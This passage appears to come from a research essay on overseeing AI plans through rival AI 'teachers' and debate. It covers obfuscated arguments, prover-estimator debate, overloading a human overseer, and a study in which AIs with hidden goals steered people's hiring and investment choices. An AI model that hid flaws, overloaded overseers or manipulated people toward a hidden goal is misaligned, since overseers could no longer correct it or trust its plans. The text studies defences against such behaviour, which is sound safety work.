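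An experiment with ordinary learners was less encouraging. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, taught people to find a fault by choosing the most informative test, the one that comes closest to halving the number of places it could be. The 144 people in the analysis trained on electrical circuits, then answered questions about circuits, a clog in a system of water pipes, and searching an ordered list. One group got feedback but no explanation, another also got explanations written by language models, and another got short explanations written by experts.

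The planned analysis found no significant difference between the groups on any of the tasks. In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who did well on their first question, the expert explanations improved performance on circuits by about one standard deviation, while the AI explanations did not help. Yet AI judges rated the AI explanations more highly. Ai and colleagues point out that the experts kept to the main decision rule, while the models were wordier and the judges didn't penalise them for it.

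If developers let other models check the lessons, both teachers might learn to write thorough, well-organised courses that impress those models but tire out the overseer. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) describes a "cognitive window", a limit on how complicated a machine's theory can be, and how much mental work it can take to apply, before an explanation harms people. A second course could push an overseer past this limit even if each course would be manageable on its own.

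### How each burden shows in the verdicts

When there are too many concepts, the overseer's verdicts become noisy. She approves more flawed plans and rejects more sound ones, and she might judge the same plan differently a month later. She would also fail simple tests of what she was taught, such as missing a pressure spike two days after the lesson on water hammer. The clearest sign would be that overseers who took either course alone had a higher d' than those who took both.

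Conflicting concepts produce a different pattern of errors. Suppose the proposing teacher says to ignore early failures because controllers need calibrating, while the opposing teacher says early failures are the most revealing because the crews haven't yet learned to work around the faults. The overseer may fully understand both ideas and apply each correctly when only that one is relevant. Her errors would be concentrated on plans with early failures, where the lessons conflict. If she sides with the teacher she heard last, reversing the order of the lessons would change her verdicts on those plans and few others.

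An overseer facing an overlong argument might know few new concepts and use them without trouble, but miss a flaw in step 300 that she would have caught in step 3. She would approve sound and flawed plans with very long arguments at about the same rate, because she would fall back on her default response when she couldn't tell which were sound.

A fall in d' doesn't by itself show which of the three burdens caused it. An experimenter could separate them by varying the number of lessons, whether the lessons agree, and how deep in the argument the flaw is. The cause matters because shorter lessons won't resolve a conflict between lessons. A clear rule for resolving conflicts could, but it won't shorten an argument.

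### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

Long arguments can be a problem for the opposing AI as well as the human, even though the AI can read every step. Barnes and Christiano described such a case in 2020 and called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

In the original 2018 form of debate, the honest side wins by pointing to a false step in the opponent's argument. But a dishonest debater can build an argument with a thousand plausible steps, at least one of them wrong, without knowing where the error is. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the bad step. A step the judge checks at random will almost certainly be correct. And the judge can't give much weight to the claim that "there is a mistake somewhere", since a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

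For example, quick tests can show that a number with hundreds of digits isn't prime without revealing what divides it. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, splits the range of possible divisors into a thousand intervals, and says that none of them contains a divisor. At least one of these statements is false, but finding out which one could require factoring the number, which may be far beyond either debater. In the earlier dispute about how many primes there are below a million, Bob could always say which half had the wrong count because he could count the primes in both halves.

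Here the honest debater could switch to showing the judge the quick test. It can't do this if it knows the answer but has no way to explain it, as AlphaZero "knows" that a bishop belongs on g5.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a solution called prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each one a probability. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. This continues until the claim is small enough for a person to judge.

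The estimator can cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the flaw. If it doesn't know which of a thousand steps is wrong, it can give each a 99.9% chance of being true. If the conclusion needs every step, and we treat the steps as independent, its probability is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, which is too low to accept. The prover has to show that particular estimates are wrong to overturn that result, and it can't if it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

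But the same estimates would also rule out a sound argument with a thousand essential steps. The protocol therefore works only if true claims have what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable arguments, where small errors in the probabilities of the parts hardly affect the conclusion. An engineer might argue that a pipe will hold because three independent safety margins would all have to fail before it burst. That argument is stable, unlike a proof in which every line depends on the previous one, because being slightly wrong about one margin changes little.

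The result also assumes that the estimator has computing power comparable to the prover's, that both play well, and that people judge the small claims correctly. An opposing teacher might well have that much computing power. The last assumption is less certain if the claims involve concepts people have only just learned.

### Whether a curriculum can hide a flaw

A curriculum can probably hide a flaw in much the same way, perhaps without containing a false step. Suppose the proposing teacher shows the overseer 300 pressure logs from other cities, each correctly labelled "settling in" or "failing". The overseer picks up a feel for the difference, as the grandmasters did from AlphaZero's continuations, and uses it to judge that the city's scheme is settling in. The opposing teacher runs a simulation and finds that the scheme fails. The examples must have misled the overseer, perhaps because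 they contain too few old iron pipes, but the fault may be spread so thinly across them that the opposing teacher can't identify a single bad one.

It could reply with 300 logs of its own. The overseer would then have two trained intuitions and no way to inspect either.

Prover-estimator debate can't be applied directly here, because a set of examples isn't a chain of claims with probabilities, but one could adapt the idea. The opposing teacher could predict how often someone with this training would be right about logs from old iron pipes, and an independent person could then test the overseer on some of those logs. If the prediction is 40% and she scores 90%, the objection fails. If she scores 45%, the city has learned that the lesson is unreliable for such pipes without anyone having to find the bad examples. This requires outside cases with known outcomes, so a wholly new kind of flaw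 could still go unnoticed.

The requirement for stability also suggests a rule for choosing lessons. If several overseers each take the same course with a different tenth of the examples missing, their verdicts on the plan should be about the same, and if they differ, they deserve less trust. But passing this test wouldn't prove much, because a bias that runs through all the examples would remain whichever tenth was removed.

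### When doubts cost less to raise than to settle

One worry about an opposing teacher is that raising a doubt takes less effort than settling it. A teacher can say "The controller may become unstable when two pumps fail together" in a few seconds, but testing that might take a week. Suppose, for illustration, that a doubt takes 5 minutes to explain and 30 minutes to settle, and that each teacher gets an hour. The opposing teacher can raise 12 doubts, and the proposing teacher can settle only 2. That leaves 10 open, so an overseer who rejects any plan with an open doubt will reject every plan.

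Doubts don't always take longer to settle than to raise. A dated work order can settle a doubt about calibration faster than anyone could explain the doubt. Some assurances, such as "we simulated every combination of failures", are also quick to give and slow to check. Obfuscated arguments have the same asymmetry, since building one is much easier than finding its bad step. So either teacher can leave the overseer with more work than she has time for, and which teacher gains depends on what she does when time runs out.

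Suppose an overseer who can keep up approves 85% of sound plans and 20% of flawed ones, and that she is overloaded on half of all plans. These are her overall approval rates if she follows a fixed default whenever she is overloaded:

| | Sound plans approved | Flawed plans approved | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overloaded | 85% | 20% | 1.88 |
| Rejects when overloaded | 42.5% | 10% | 1.09 |
| Approves when overloaded | 92.5% | 60% | 1.19 |

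Overload makes the overseer much worse at telling sound plans from flawed ones, whichever default she uses. But if she defaults to rejection, she approves only 10% of flawed plans, so a test that used only flawed plans would make overload look like an improvement, as it would with blanket doubt.

Whether it is better to approve or reject by default depends on how common flawed plans are and how much harm they do. If one plan in ten is flawed, rejecting is better only when approving a flawed plan is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a sound one. Approving a plan that cracks a water main could easily be that bad, but approving a slightly inefficient pumping schedule wouldn't be.

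The default also gives one of the teachers a reason to overload her. An opposing teacher rewarded for rejections benefits from overloading her if she defaults to rejection, and the proposing teacher benefits if she defaults to approval. Christiano's tie would weaken both incentives if neither teacher earned anything from it and the plan then went to a small trial. A teacher that expected to lose might still confuse her to get a tie, so the trial would have to be likely enough to expose that teacher.

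We don't know which default overseers would adopt. Chen and colleagues' model auditors grew harsher as the accounts they checked got longer, which suggests overseers would default to rejection. But a tired official facing a deadline and a confident AI might default to approval.

### Ways to lighten the load

Only one of the remedies below seems to have had a direct trial with people.

| Remedy | How it might help | Evidence from people |
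|---|---|---|
| Equal time limits | Fewer concepts to learn | None as a remedy |
| Alternating order | Neither side always gets the better slot | Shows that order matters |
| Shared vocabulary | She learns each idea once | None with rival teachers |
| Tests on outside cases | Shows which lessons failed | Used with single teachers |
| A separate overseer for each course | Half as much for each to learn | None |
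| A third party that only comments | Warns her about steering | 120 people |
| Critics who revise the lesson first | One shorter lesson | None |

Equal time limits would cap the total, but they don't make the contest fair if doubts take six times as long to settle as to raise. A better rule would limit how much of the overseer's time each teacher can use, including the time needed to settle the doubts it raises. The opposing teacher in the earlier example would then get through one or two doubts in its hour, and would have a reason to pick the most serious ones.

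Order matters, since judges of the detective stories were right far more often when the truthful side spoke first. Alternating the order from plan to plan stops one teacher from always having the advantage of going first, but order can still affect any single verdict, because the overseer hears each plan's lessons in only one order. Giving half the overseers each order and comparing their verdicts would at least show when the verdict depended on the order.

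If the two teachers agreed on a list of terms before the lessons started, they could keep the overseer from learning the same idea twice under two names. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people need new words to understand AI because machines form concepts that don't match human ones. The teachers would have to negotiate the list carefully, because a term can favor one side. For example, "calibration period" implies that the early failures don't count, so it would help the proposing teacher more than a neutral name such as "the first two trials".

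The city can learn which lessons to cut by testing the overseer on cases that neither teacher chose, though testing doesn't reduce the load by itself. The chess study similarly removed concepts that didn't help a machine student, then tested people on unseen puzzles. The experiment by Ai and colleagues is a reason not to let AI judges make all the cuts.

If each course goes to a different overseer, nobody has to absorb both, but someone has to combine the verdicts. In the illustrative figures from the beginning, an overseer with only the proposing teacher approved 90% of sound plans and 70% of flawed ones. Suppose a colleague with only the opposing teacher approves 50% and 22%. If their errors are independent and both must approve, 45% of sound plans and about 15% of flawed ones get through. That gives a d' of 0.89, a little better than the 0.76 or 0.77 each achieves alone. Averaging their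 confidence instead of requiring both to approve would raise d' to about 1.08. Real overseers who read the same trial record would share some errors, so the gain would be smaller. Neither overseer could notice that calibration and hot weather interact, because each has learned about only one of them.

The direct trial with people, *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), tested an AI that watches a conversation and comments on it. Each of the 120 participants talked to an AI before making each of four decisions: whom to hire, which files to let a coding agent read, which strategy to present to a board, and which fund to invest in. In two of the four tasks, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. Half of the conditions included a "warden", a weaker model that read the conversation and could privately warn the person but couldn't block anything.

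The AI with a hidden goal got its way 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it. The warden also reduced the success of honest AIs by 8.6 percentage points, so it caused some needless doubt, but this drop was much smaller, which suggests the warden did more than make people suspicious of everything. The warden was a weaker model, which is encouraging because an overseer's helpers may well be weaker than the AI that made the plan.

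Whether the warden does more good than harm depends on what share of AIs have hidden goals. If every decision matters equally, the warden prevents 35 bad decisions per hundred conversations with a manipulative AI and spoils 8.6 good ones per hundred with an honest AI, so it helps overall only if more than about one AI in five is manipulative. That threshold may be too high, because some of the spoiled decisions were sensible compromises. For example, when the coding agent asked for a folder, people with a warden often offered it just the files it needed.

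Hiring is the task most like judging a curriculum, because the AI could steer people by choosing which of a candidate's real qualities to emphasize. The warden did worst there. It lowered the manipulative AI's success by 19 points, which wasn't statistically significant, compared with 38 to 45 points in the other tasks. It also too often mistook an honest discussion of trade-offs for steering. A warden adds little to the overseer's load because it teaches her nothing about water networks, but that also means its warnings about her teacher won't give her a concept she lacks.

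Two rival critics could instead argue over a lesson in private and send the overseer one revised version. The closest study is *Hierarchical Pedagogical Oversight* (Sadhu and Dhor, 2025), though its critics graded tutors' replies and never rewrote them, and no student took part. A permissive critic and a strict critic argued over whether a reply in a mathematics lesson was helpful. A "devil's advocate" challenged both critics, who revised their positions before other agents reached a verdict. On 1,214 dialogues, the system scored 0.845 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.812 for GPT-4o, a larger model working alone. Without the devil's advocate, the system scored 0.803.

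The system judged a tutor's guidance too harshly in 107 cases and too generously in 81. Sadhu and Dhor found that the devil's advocate sometimes made the judge too strict by asking whether a good hint was "actionable enough". The permissive critic also misled the judge, for example by persuading it that "You're doing great! Keep trying" counted as guidance. Critics who revised lessons for an overseer could make either kind of mistake, deleting a subtle but important warning or leaving in an empty reassurance, and she would never see the earlier draft. The city could have someone else compare the drafts with the final lesson, at least for a sample of plans, to check what the critics removed.
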